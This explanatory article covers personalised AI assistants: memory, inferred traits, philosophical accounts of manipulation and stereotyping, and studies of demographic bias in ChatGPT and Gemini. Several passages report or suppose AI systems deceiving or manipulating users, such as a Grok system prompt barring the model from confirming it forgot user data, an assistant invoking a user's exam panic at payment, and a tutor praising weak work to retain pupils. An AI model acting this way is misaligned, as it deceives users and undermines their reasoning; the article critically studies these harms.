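# Personalised AI services: manipulation, stereotyping, consent and safeguards

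## What is a personalised AI service, and how does it adapt to a user?

A personalised AI service is a program that automatically adapts its output to the individual using it. For example, a tutoring system might pick a pupil's next exercise based on earlier mistakes, and a shopping assistant might list vegetarian dishes first for a customer who once mentioned not eating meat. General chatbots such as ChatGPT now adapt in this way across almost any subject, because people ask the same assistant about homework, symptoms and dinner plans. Some of the information such a service holds about a person comes from that person, and the service guesses the rest.

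*Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), an issue brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, distinguishes a chatbot's personalisation from its personality, which are easy to confuse. In the brief, personalisation covers features that adapt to one user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Personality covers a system's human-like manner, which might be friendly, terse, humorous or sceptical. Google's Gemini is personalised when it draws on someone's search history to answer a question. Anthropic's instruction to its Claude Opus 4 model not to open a reply by praising the question concerned personality, because it applied to every user. The two overlap, because a user can ask for an upbeat running coach and the system can remember the request. However, they raise different problems. A warm manner can foster dependence even when the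 system has stored nothing about the user, and a service with a flat manner can still infer that a user is poor from the region they live in.

### What the model works from

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, produces text roughly one word at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation as a small change to the formula for these probabilities, from p(next word | words so far) to p(next word | words so far, this user). The most likely answer to the same question can therefore differ from person to person.

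The extra term is often just more text, which the service puts in front of the user's question before it reaches the model. The operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first, and the user normally does not see them. Bogen points out in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that xAI used the system prompt of its Grok chatbot to forbid the model from ever confirming that it had forgotten something about a user. Facts about the user, excerpts from old conversations and search results can follow. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, but Kirk and colleagues note that these windows have grown large enough to hold an entire user profile.

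In training on user ratings, people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This normally changes the model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such training had typically relied on fewer than 100 people, whose tastes then became the default for hundreds of millions. They see personalisation partly as a remedy for this. A developer could also use one person's ratings to adjust a model for that person alone, but this takes more work than adding a paragraph to a prompt.

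### One question, two users

Suppose Maria and James got the same mark in the same introductory statistics course, and each asks the same assistant, "Which course should I take next?" With no other information about them, the assistant would give them much the same reply.

The most visible way to change how a service responds is an explicit instruction. ChatGPT users can fill in custom instructions, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* defines as direct guidance about what the system should know and how it should respond. Maria has written that she is a nurse and likes short answers. James has left the box empty. So far, only Maria's answer changes, becoming shorter and leaning towards health care.

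An assistant can also adapt through memory, the information it stores about a user and carries from one conversation to the next. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, and it can also save details unasked. James once told it that he wants to become a data analyst, and it saved that. It also saved Maria's remark that she finds mathematics stressful, which she typed on one bad evening before an exam. Both entries accurately record what the users wrote, but Maria's is a poor guide to what she can do now.

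The assistant can also retrieve passages from past chats even if it saved no entry about them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context seems likely to help. Here the assistant finds Maria's complaints about night shifts and starts to favour courses she can take in small pieces.

Linked accounts give a service much more information about a user. ChatGPT can read a connected Gmail account, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list several additions in September and October: credit reports, explanations of connected health records, bank accounts for American users on the free plan, and Apple's mail and calendar. James's inbox contains a receipt for a programming textbook, which fits his stated plan. Maria connected her health records months ago for an unrelated reason. Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology,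 asks what would stop an all-purpose assistant that has interpreted someone's blood tests and budget from using both when that person wants career advice. Companies can build in ways to keep information separate. ChatGPT's "project-only" memory setting, for example, separates the chats in one project from everything else, but the user has to know about it and remember to use it in time.

The assistant may also act on an inferred attribute, a trait that the system has guessed and the user has not disclosed. The guess can come from a name, a dialect, a voice or a choice of topics. Anything in the input that signals a user's group is a demographic cue, and adapting to traits guessed in this way is implicit personalisation. Neither Maria nor James has mentioned gender, but their names suggest one, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use the account name when it is relevant. If Maria's English has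 small errors, a model might also pitch its advice at a lower level. Caswell notes in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they once stated, but a wrong assumption is much harder to see. Some guesses affect only the wording of a single reply and never enter a profile, so there is no entry to correct.

The last kind of adaptation is ranking, which often happens before the model starts writing its answer. To recommend a course, the assistant has to look some up, and memory can shape that search, much as a stored dietary preference narrows a search for restaurants. For James, it might search for intermediate data analysis courses with programming, and for Maria, a gentle maths refresher. The course provider's own recommender may then sort the results by predicted interest, and the assistant bases its answer on the top few.

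So James reads that he is ready for machine learning, and Maria reads that she should review her algebra. Tailoring improves parts of her answer, such as the short modules that fit around night shifts. But the algebra advice is based on one bad evening and perhaps on a guess from her name or grammar. Such a guess would be stereotyping, which means treating a person according to a generalisation about a group instead of evidence about them. Neither user sees the other's answer, so neither has a reason to question their own. ChatGPT can list the sources of a personalised reply underneath it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

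### From Grundy to Dots

Early designers openly put the stereotypes in by hand. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that suggested novels as a librarian would. The *Preface* to a 1988 volume on user modelling, the study of how programs represent their users, names it as one possible starting point of the field. Rich reasoned that a program cannot ask dozens of questions before it becomes useful, and that people describe themselves unreliably. She therefore thought it should form an impression of the reader, as a librarian does.

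Grundy, a book-recommending program, asked users for their name and a few words describing themselves. Each answer could trigger a stereotype, which was a set of predicted traits. Each trait had a value, often on a scale from −5 to +5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. In Rich's sample session, the name John triggered the stereotype MAN, which predicted that he would tolerate violence and dislike romance. John also described himself as Jewish, from which the program inferred that he had liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. Grundy picked one strongly marked trait, gathered the books that matched it and scored each of them against John's whole profile. John turned down the first suggestion, a book about a girl who almost becomes a nun. Grundy then went through its reasons one by one, asked him which was wrong, and changed the entry on religion.

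Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They rated 102 of its tailored suggestions good and 39 bad (72% good), compared with 54 good and 60 bad for books chosen at random (47% good). The advantage looks real, but some of it may come from how Grundy described the books rather than which books it chose. For tailored suggestions, it used the reader's profile to decide which features of the book to mention, whereas for random suggestions it also chose the features at random. Rich did not report checking whether readers enjoyed the novels afterwards.

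Rich knew that stereotypes only describe tendencies and built Grundy to revise them. After a series of intellectual men had used it, the MAN stereotype predicted noticeably less interest in suspense. Rich thought even a designer's raw prejudices would probably be "significantly better than nothing" as a starting point. Grundy stored a justification for every entry in a profile, so anyone inspecting it could trace "liberal" back to "Jewish". A language model learns comparable associations from its training text but stores no such justifications.

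Today's assistants gained memory in stages, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes for ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved mainly what users told it to remember. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and records what seems useful. A stronger version followed in June 2026 and updates old entries as time passes. For example, after a user's planned trip to Singapore, it records the trip as past, and ChatGPT stops suggesting restaurants there.

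Since September 2026, two large companies have combined this kind of stored knowledge with the ability to act. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent, with its own cloud computer and browser, that works across a person's apps and learns from conversations. It can book travel, shop and send email, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Users choose which apps it can use and can tell it to forget things, and Meta (2026) says it does not share their conversations with its advertising systems. Muse carries no advertising, though the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

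OpenAI responded three weeks later with Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT that can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, offers two meals with prices and waits for approval before it orders. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan, and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. With an agent like this, Maria would not have to ask her question. The agent could detect that her course had ended, select two others and choose when to suggest them. She would still approve the enrolment, but she would be choosing between the two courses the agent had selected.

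### Benefits and risks

The plainest argument for personalisation is that it makes answers more relevant. OpenAI compares ChatGPT's answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography with and without memory. With memory, ChatGPT names a part that fits the camera and housing the user already owns, instead of giving a long checklist and leaving the user to work out what is compatible. Personalisation can also help people understand. Berrick and Gray give the example of a tutor that tracks which concepts a student has mastered and adjusts its explanations. Better access may matter most to the people whom defaults serve worst. Kirk and colleagues mention speakers of dialects and neglected languages, people with disabilities, and anyone outside the culture that a model's defaults reflect. For example, an earlier system put Western customs first when asked what a wedding looks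 like.

These gains have been measured less thoroughly than they have been demonstrated. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays results from OpenAI's own tests, in which ChatGPT's recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to their preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These scores measure whether the system uses what it has stored, but not whether the user is better off as a result, and in Maria's case the problem was that the system faithfully used a stored remark.

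Kirk and colleagues give the most general account of the possible benefits and risks of personalised language models, both for individuals and for society.

| Level | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to finish a task | Effort: unpaid work giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness: answers that fit the person's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and addiction |
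| Individual | Respect for diverse values | Reinforcement of the user's existing biases |
| Individual | Autonomy: control over how the model behaves | Essentialism and profiling: sorting people without their consent |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism: unhealthy attachment, oversharing |
| Individual | | Loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility | Unequal access to the technology |
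| Society | Diversity and representation | Polarisation |
| Society | Wider participation in shaping AI | Malicious use, including fraud and political persuasion |
| Society | Higher productivity | Loss of jobs |
| Society | | Environmental costs |

Kirk and colleagues do not give frequencies for the entries in the map or rank them by likelihood or severity. The map is more useful for showing how the entries are connected. People can easily rely too much on an assistant because it is very useful, and one that seems to understand its users encourages them to share private information, which then needs protecting. Companies have an interest in both effects. Berrick and Gray attribute the spread of personalisation mainly to user demand, but add that providers expect it to lengthen sessions and increase sales. Bogen thinks companies also use it to keep customers who could otherwise switch easily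 between rather similar models.

The risks also depend on how a system learns about its users. Kirk and colleagues argue that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system learns traits implicitly, while explicit ratings do more to narrow what users see to what they already like. Asking people outright also takes up their time, and may take the most from minorities, who have the most to correct in a default built around others. Rich faced the same choice in 1979 and chose to have the system guess, partly because users found it annoying to describe themselves to a machine.

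## When does tailoring become manipulation or stereotyping?

Suppose Maria follows her assistant's advice and pays for the algebra refresher. She could complain of manipulation if the assistant played on her fear of mathematics to persuade her, or of stereotyping if it underestimated her because of her name. Philosophers disagree about what would make either complaint correct. The disagreement matters in practice because a company that checks its assistant only for hidden tactics will allow some conduct that a company checking for harm would stop, and will stop some that the other would allow.

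### Persuasion, nudges, deception and coercion

Manipulation is one of several ways of changing what someone does, and any of them could have put Maria on the same course.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts and reasons that she can examine | The assistant points out that the machine learning course assumes algebra she has not studied |
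| Nudge | A change in presentation that removes no option | The refresher appears at the top of the list |
| Deception | A false belief | The assistant tells her the machine learning course is full when it still has places |
| Coercion | No acceptable alternative remains | Her employer threatens to dismiss her unless she enrols |
| Manipulation | Something bypasses or undermines her reasoning | The assistant brings up her panic before the exam just as she hesitates over the payment |

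Nudges are the hardest of these to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the word for changes in how a choice is presented that predictably shift behaviour without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more troubling example. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to put one figure first, so choosing the order deliberately cannot be manipulative. Noggle answers that passengers on a crowded train will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for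 the same job out of the door as it closes.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word hypernudge for a nudge that software fits to one person, using data about them, and keeps adjusting as they respond. Maria's list of courses could work like this, with its order, wording and timing all chosen because they have influenced her before. Shoppers in a cafeteria all see the same shelf and can work out what the manager wants them to buy, but Maria would find it much harder to tell what her list is meant to make her choose, because she has never seen anyone else's. Whether this makes the hypernudge manipulative depends on what manipulation is.

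### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is unaware of and could not easily discover by asking what affected their decision. They think manipulation can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy, or ability to make up their own minds. Influence can be open even if people don't understand all the psychology behind it. Smokers, for example, can tell roughly why a frightening picture is on the packet. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the picture to turn smokers into drinkers. This account fits personalisation well, since stored remarks and guesses about a user can shape an answer without appearing in it.

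However, some manipulation happens openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. In Klenk's digital version, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

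Defenders of the hidden-influence account can deny that these are cases of manipulation. They argue that if Janice cannot resist the guilt, Mike has coerced her, and if she can but does not, she has made her own decision for a bad reason. This is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's flattery, it no longer counts as manipulation, although the salesman has done nothing differently. One can answer the salesman case, though not Janice's, by separating the practice of manipulation from its success, just as a liar whom nobody believes has still lied.

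Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, focuses on the person doing the influencing. He describes belief, desire and emotion as levers that a manipulator adjusts, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds her that she may lose her job, so that she will be too anxious to argue. The reminder is true and Jack makes it openly, but it is manipulative because it has nothing to do with the holidays. The assistant that mentions Maria's panic at the moment of payment does much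 the same.

On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends more on the direction in which it moves someone than on the method. Vividly describing starving children so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight appeals to the emotions, but Noggle calls this non-rational counselling, not manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant attempt to clarify the concept.

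Noggle's account is weakest when the influencer is sincere. He measures the ideals by what the influencer believes, which makes manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who uses emotional tricks but sincerely believes in the product. Noggle accepts that this advertiser does not manipulate anyone, though the advertising may be wrong for other reasons. Janice's father, Mike, is a harder case. In the version Klenk quotes, he thinks extreme guilt is exactly what she ought to feel, so by Noggle's test he does not manipulate her. Barnhill's earlier draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, told the story differently. There, Mike's real objection was the cost of the trip and he thought the guilt was excessive, so by the same test he did manipulate her. Yet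 Janice goes through the same thing in both versions. Nagging and peer pressure are also awkward for the account, since they can wear someone down without giving them any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since widened it to cover pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement.

A third idea is that manipulation works against the target's interests. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Barnhill as adding this condition to Noggle's account. Stated that simply, it fails on an example from her own draft. A patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks, flirtatiously, whether he is going to make her beg, and then he takes it. The medicine greatly reduces his risk of another heart attack, but the nurse has still manipulated him. Barnhill's actual formula is therefore weaker, and requires that the influence make someone fall short of the ideals in a way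 that is *typically* not in their self-interest, or probably not in the situation at hand. Taking medicine to please a flirtatious nurse is a poor habit, even if it does some good this time. Without any reference to self-interest, an adviser who openly appeals to a politician's excessive ambition would count as a manipulator, and Barnhill thinks that adviser is only giving advice.

None of these accounts fits a computer program easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases or time on the platform. It could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative in a human being, although nobody intended them and the program has no opinion about which emotions suit the user. Klenk's proposal handles this case better. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the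 influencer wants a certain response and disregards whether the chosen method shows the person any reasons for it. By this definition, a company manipulates people if it lets software pick whichever message sells best without checking how the message works, even if each message is harmless. The definition is very broad. It also covers parents of small children and well-meaning designers of nudges, and Klenk accepts that manipulation in his sense is often permissible.

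It seems best to treat damage to reasoning as the core of manipulation, and secrecy and loss as common signs of it. This leaves the boundary vague. Hardly any real tactic bypasses reasoning altogether, as subliminal messages would if they worked the way popular stories suggest. Dressing smartly for an interview influences people non-rationally, but hardly anyone objects to it. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no exact definition. An auditor can still ask how a particular message affects the user's ability to weigh the decision, which is usually easier to answer than whether the message counts as manipulation.

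### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two harms to make manipulation measurable in a set of experiments at Google DeepMind. Process harm comes from trying to bypass someone's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The nurse causes process harm without outcome harm. An assistant that frightens a user into buying useless insurance causes both, but if its scare tactics fail, it causes only process harm. Honest advice can also turn out badly, so a bad outcome doesn't prove manipulation.

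Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh it. The philosopher Sarah Buss, by contrast, points out that manipulated people still make their own choices. She argues that a self-governing person would not want to abolish manipulation altogether, because it is common in courtship, for example. Her opponents reply that false information and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy even if the choice remains theirs. Marcia Baron takes the middle position that there is a presumption against manipulation, which sometimes lapses completely, as with a feint in sport. It might also lapse for a runner who tells an assistant to shame them out of bed every morning. Few users have given instructions like that, so the presumption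 stands for most personalised services.

The distinction also affects testing. A developer can count manipulative tactics in a model's answers before release, but the outcome depends on how real people respond and may take months to appear.

### What is wrong with stereotyping?

Many stereotypes are false, but tailoring can be stereotyping even when the generalisation behind it is true. Suppose that women on Maria's statistics course really did need an algebra refresher more often than men. The assistant would still have sent a woman back to algebra while encouraging a man with the same mark.

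Perhaps the wrong lies in ignoring the individual. In *Erin Beeghly's "What's Wrong with Stereotyping?"*, an introduction to her book, Beeghly (2025) describes a photograph of Barbara Gittings, an early American gay rights activist, at a rally before the Stonewall riots of 1969. Her sign demanded that homosexuals be judged as individuals. The same complaint fits Maria, whose mark was a better guide than her name. But as a general theory it condemns too much, because even a fair reading of her mark relies on how other students with that mark have done. A new user has supplied almost no evidence, so a service must ask, guess or give everyone the same answer. In the plan for her book, Beeghly (2019) raised the possibility that stereotyping might never be wrong, because people cannot think or act without it.

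Another answer is that stereotyping demeans people. This explains why guessing that a woman is weak at mathematics is worse than guessing that she wants shoulder-length hair. But it does not cover every case either. An assistant that showed women slightly fewer well-paid jobs might insult nobody, because the women would not see the missing jobs, but it would still leave them poorer.

In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, Beeghly uses the testimony of women of colour in a 1981 feminist anthology, *This Bridge Called My Back*, and concludes that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or causes harm, so no single explanation covers every case. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, summarises Beeghly's finished book as arguing that the wrongs of stereotyping are many and diverse. Beeghly's account leaves open what disrespect and harm have in common, and definitions of manipulation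 as either trickery or pressure face the same standard complaint. This is less of a problem when judging a personalised service, because one can ask about disrespect and harm separately, though someone still has to decide how much harm is too much.

Beeghly interprets both halves using theories of discrimination, which she applies to chatbots in joint work with computer scientists and a legal scholar. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, describes direct discrimination as treating someone unequally because of their group. Indirect discrimination occurs when a service treats everybody alike but serves one group worse, as when a chatbot gives everyone generic answers that suit the majority. Some philosophers would use the word "discrimination" only for the direct kind, but the indirect kind still puts people at a disadvantage.

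For some users, avoiding stereotyped answers means accepting generic ones. If a Black user lets a chatbot take race into account, it may stereotype them, and if they refuse, they get answers designed around somebody else. Wang and colleagues call this the personalisation double bind. They asked 1,200 Americans to rate their worry about each kind of answer from 0 to 10. Black respondents averaged 6.4 for stereotyped answers and 6.2 for generic ones, while White respondents averaged 3.6 and 4.8. White respondents could reduce their larger worry by turning personalisation on, but Black respondents were about equally worried either way.

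### Five cases

**Haircuts by gender.** A chatbot that suggests different haircuts to women and men does not interfere with anyone's reasoning, because the user asked for ideas and can picture the results. It does generalise from gender, which does most people no harm. Wang and colleagues still warn that this treats everyone in a group as alike and can lead to men and women being shown different things. A woman who wants a crew cut has to ask again, which is a small harm. The suggestion may also be disrespectful if the chatbot has guessed someone's gender wrongly or ignores a stated preference.

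**Historically Black colleges** are American institutions founded to educate Black students when many other colleges excluded them. If an applicant has said he would like to attend one, an assistant that suggests them is relying on evidence about him. If he has only mentioned that he is Black, the assistant is generalising, but adding two such colleges to a list that already fits his grades and budget seems respectful and useful. Using them to replace other colleges he could get into would be direct discrimination, and he would be unlikely to notice what was missing. An assistant that never mentioned them to anybody would avoid direct discrimination but might discriminate indirectly. Guessing his race from his name adds a risk, because the guess may be wrong and he never offered the information.

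**Simpler feedback for a pupil learning English.** Explaining the same physics mistake in shorter sentences helps the pupil, and identical feedback for the whole class could disadvantage a child who cannot read it. But the pupil gets less help if the tutor also leaves out the harder criticisms. Doing so because of a foreign surname is stereotyping. Basing the decision on the pupil's own essays is not, though the lower standard can do the same damage. If a designer has the tutor praise weak work as if it met the normal standard, to keep pupils using the app, that is manipulation on all three accounts, because it is hidden, creates a false belief and harms the pupil.

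A label on a sponsored product shows that someone paid for the placement, but not why this user is seeing the product now. Suppose an assistant shows an advert for a sleep aid the night after a user wrote about being desperate for rest. On the hidden-influence account, the label removes only part of the secrecy. On Noggle's account, the wording matters more. A plain statement of price and ingredients is acceptable, but a message meant to inflate the user's fear of another bad night is not, however clearly it is labelled. The product may also be good value, in which case the user suffers no outcome harm. A label therefore protects well against one kind of deception but only weakly against manipulation.

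The accounts differ most over open appeals to guilt, such as a vaccination message that says "Your grandmother could catch it from you." Nothing is hidden, so the message isn't manipulative on the hidden-influence account. On Noggle's account, it isn't manipulative either if the sender believes the risk is real and the guilt proportionate. Barnhill draws the same line in her draft, in which a father does not manipulate his daughter by telling her that embezzling was wrong, although she feels guilty and returns the money. If the sender knowingly exaggerates the danger to the grandmother, the message becomes manipulative, even if vaccination is in the recipient's interest. Personalisation could make this worse. If an assistant remembered the user's guilt over a parent's death from an unrelated cause and brought it up here, it would be using the tactic Jack used on Jill.

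The haircut example involves stereotyping but no manipulation. The sleep aid can involve manipulation without stereotyping, because the user described the weakness personally. Both can occur when a service uses a stereotype to infer someone's weakness. Zaire's baby adverts may be based only on a generalisation about women approaching thirty. An assistant might guess from someone's vocabulary that they are old, assume that old people fear fraud, and sell them insurance with alarming stories. Checking these guesses would end the stereotyping but not necessarily the manipulation, since the user may really be 75 and afraid of fraud. Better evidence about an individual is the usual remedy for stereotyping, but it also gives anyone who wants to manipulate that person more information to use.

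## Do AI systems stereotype the people they personalise for?

Language models often stereotype users when researchers tell the models which group a user belongs to. But when 800 people asked their own assistants preset questions in 2025, most of the answers hardly differed by race or gender. Several later studies help explain why these results differ.

### How researchers put an identity into a prompt

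To test whether a model treats Black and White users differently, researchers usually send it the same question many times and change only the demographic cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of cue. One of the test questions is whether someone who has had unexplained weight loss for two days should see a doctor. Two of the cues are lines added to the question and formatted like entries in an assistant's memory. One gives the user's name as Tyrone, and the other states that the user is a Black male. The third cue is dialect, with the question rewritten in African American Vernacular English, which many Black Americans speak, so that it begins "I done had unexplained weight loss". The fourth is an old conversation, placed before the question, by a real person who had reported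 their race and gender. The right answer does not depend on race or gender, so a consistent difference between groups counts as bias.

A model may also make guesses about a user that never appear in its answers. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) looked for such guesses in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, three small models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They built 14,000 artificial chats from templates. The simulated user either gave a neutral greeting or stated an age, gender, race or social class, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or friends' jokes. Some chats mentioned only neutral items, such as bread, while in others every item fitted a stereotype of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

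The researchers read the models' guesses with a probe, a simple classifier that learns which patterns in a model's internal numbers go with which kind of user. They trained it only on greetings that either stated the trait or gave no information about it, so the probe could not learn the stereotypes itself. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, it classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of chats, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of chats. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

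The models sometimes inferred a trait wrongly even after the user had stated it. If a user gave one gender and then talked about hobbies associated with another, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's stories and advice also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. However, real users seldom bring up six stereotyped interests in a row, and Gemma's probe readings also became erratic in neutral chats. A probe also shows only that a model holds some information, which the model may not use when it gives advice.

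Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT itself, using politics instead of race or gender. They gave it four opinions, on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects in fresh chats. More answers mentioned "economy" and "local" when the opinions were Republican, and more mentioned "democracy" and "global" when they were Democratic. The results were similar whether ChatGPT got the opinions from custom instructions or from memory. The study used three accounts, and ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts anyway, so it shows that political opinions can affect answers on other subjects but not how often they do. ChatGPT also had better evidence for its guess about the user than a name or a hobby, since the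 user had stated four political views.

### What people's own assistants told them

Wang and colleagues studied what people want from chatbots and what they get. They surveyed 1,200 people. Each saw 20 questions from a set of 60, most of them based on OpenAI's list of how people use ChatGPT, and marked which answers they would want personalised. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, explains that this meant automatic tailoring that the user had not requested in the question. Demand varied by question, with 66% wanting a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?" but only 21% wanting one for help with Python code. People wanted personalisation for more than half of the questions about travel and employment, but for less than a third of those about law and technology.

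For the field study, the researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In April and May 2025, each participant switched personalisation on, pasted 13 set questions into their own account and sent back the answers. Seven of the questions, including ones about films, cuisines, haircuts and dating apps, asked for five recommendations each and also appeared in the survey.

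Wang and colleagues scored personalisation by taking the five most common recommendations for each question, averaging the share of users who received each one, and subtracting that average from one. Suppose 100 people each ask for five films, and the five most common films appear on 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 of their lists. The average share is 70%, so the score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. This means that on average 30% of a person's list, or 1.5 of the five films, comes from outside the five most common. If everyone got the same five films, the score would be zero.

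By this measure, both chatbots usually personalised more than people wanted, but two problems weaken that finding. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same person can ask twice and get two different lists, and the score counts this variation as personalisation. The researchers also compared the score, which is a share of suggestions, with the share of people who wanted a personalised answer. In the film example, the two figures would match if 30% of people wanted tailoring, even if all the unusual films went to the other 70%.

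Low scores are easier to interpret. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one. People also wanted more tailoring than they got in dating app recommendations. ChatGPT named an app aimed at queer people to 14 of its 77 queer users, and BLK, an app for Black singles, to 6 of 189 Black users. It recommended Grindr, which mainly serves queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom said they were queer men. GPT-4o mini, the model behind these answers, never named such specialised apps when the researchers queried it without a user account. ChatGPT was therefore adapting its recommendations to something, though apparently not very accurately.

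Wang and colleagues then compared how often each suggestion appeared in the answers given to different groups, such as women and men, and shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Chance could explain most of the differences. Haircuts were the clearest exception, because both chatbots gave women and men different suggestions. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods by gender. Preliminary evidence suggests that men saw cards with slightly higher annual fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. Expensive cards often carry better rewards, so it is not obvious which gender got the better cards, but there is no good reason for gender to affect either answer.

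Finally, the researchers put the questions to the models using simulated users, as laboratory studies usually do. When the prompt included "Keep in mind that I am Black", GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of simulated users, compared with 6% of simulated White users. It recommended *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no man, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no woman. Gemini recommended the same films to the same groups almost as consistently. By contrast, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* only once across the 400 real users, half of whom were Black.

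The simulated test used a sentence beginning "Keep in mind", which is close to an instruction, and few people talk to a chatbot like that. Its results show what a model does when someone asks it to take race into account, but they are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The field study had about 200 people of each race or gender per chatbot, so it could easily have missed small differences. It also compared only lists of items, so it would not have detected a chatbot recommending the same five films to everyone but explaining them condescendingly to some.

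### Testing the double bind

The two studies together allow a test of the personalisation double bind, the claim that some users have to choose between stereotyped and generic answers. Wang and colleagues adapt the idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who describes an oppressive double bind as a choice in which people help to maintain their own oppression whichever option they take.

The survey supports the argument's claim about people's fears. Women, like Black respondents, were about equally worried about generic and stereotyped answers (5.7 and 5.6 out of 10), while men were more worried about generic answers (5.3) than stereotyped ones (3.6). Black respondents wanted the chatbot to consider race in 16.7% of tasks, against 11.1% for White respondents, and women wanted it to consider gender in 23.0%, against 19.9% for men. These gaps are modest, and even Black respondents preferred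 to leave race out of most tasks. When all 1,200 respondents wrote their own instructions about what a chatbot should personalise, only 14 mentioned demographic traits.

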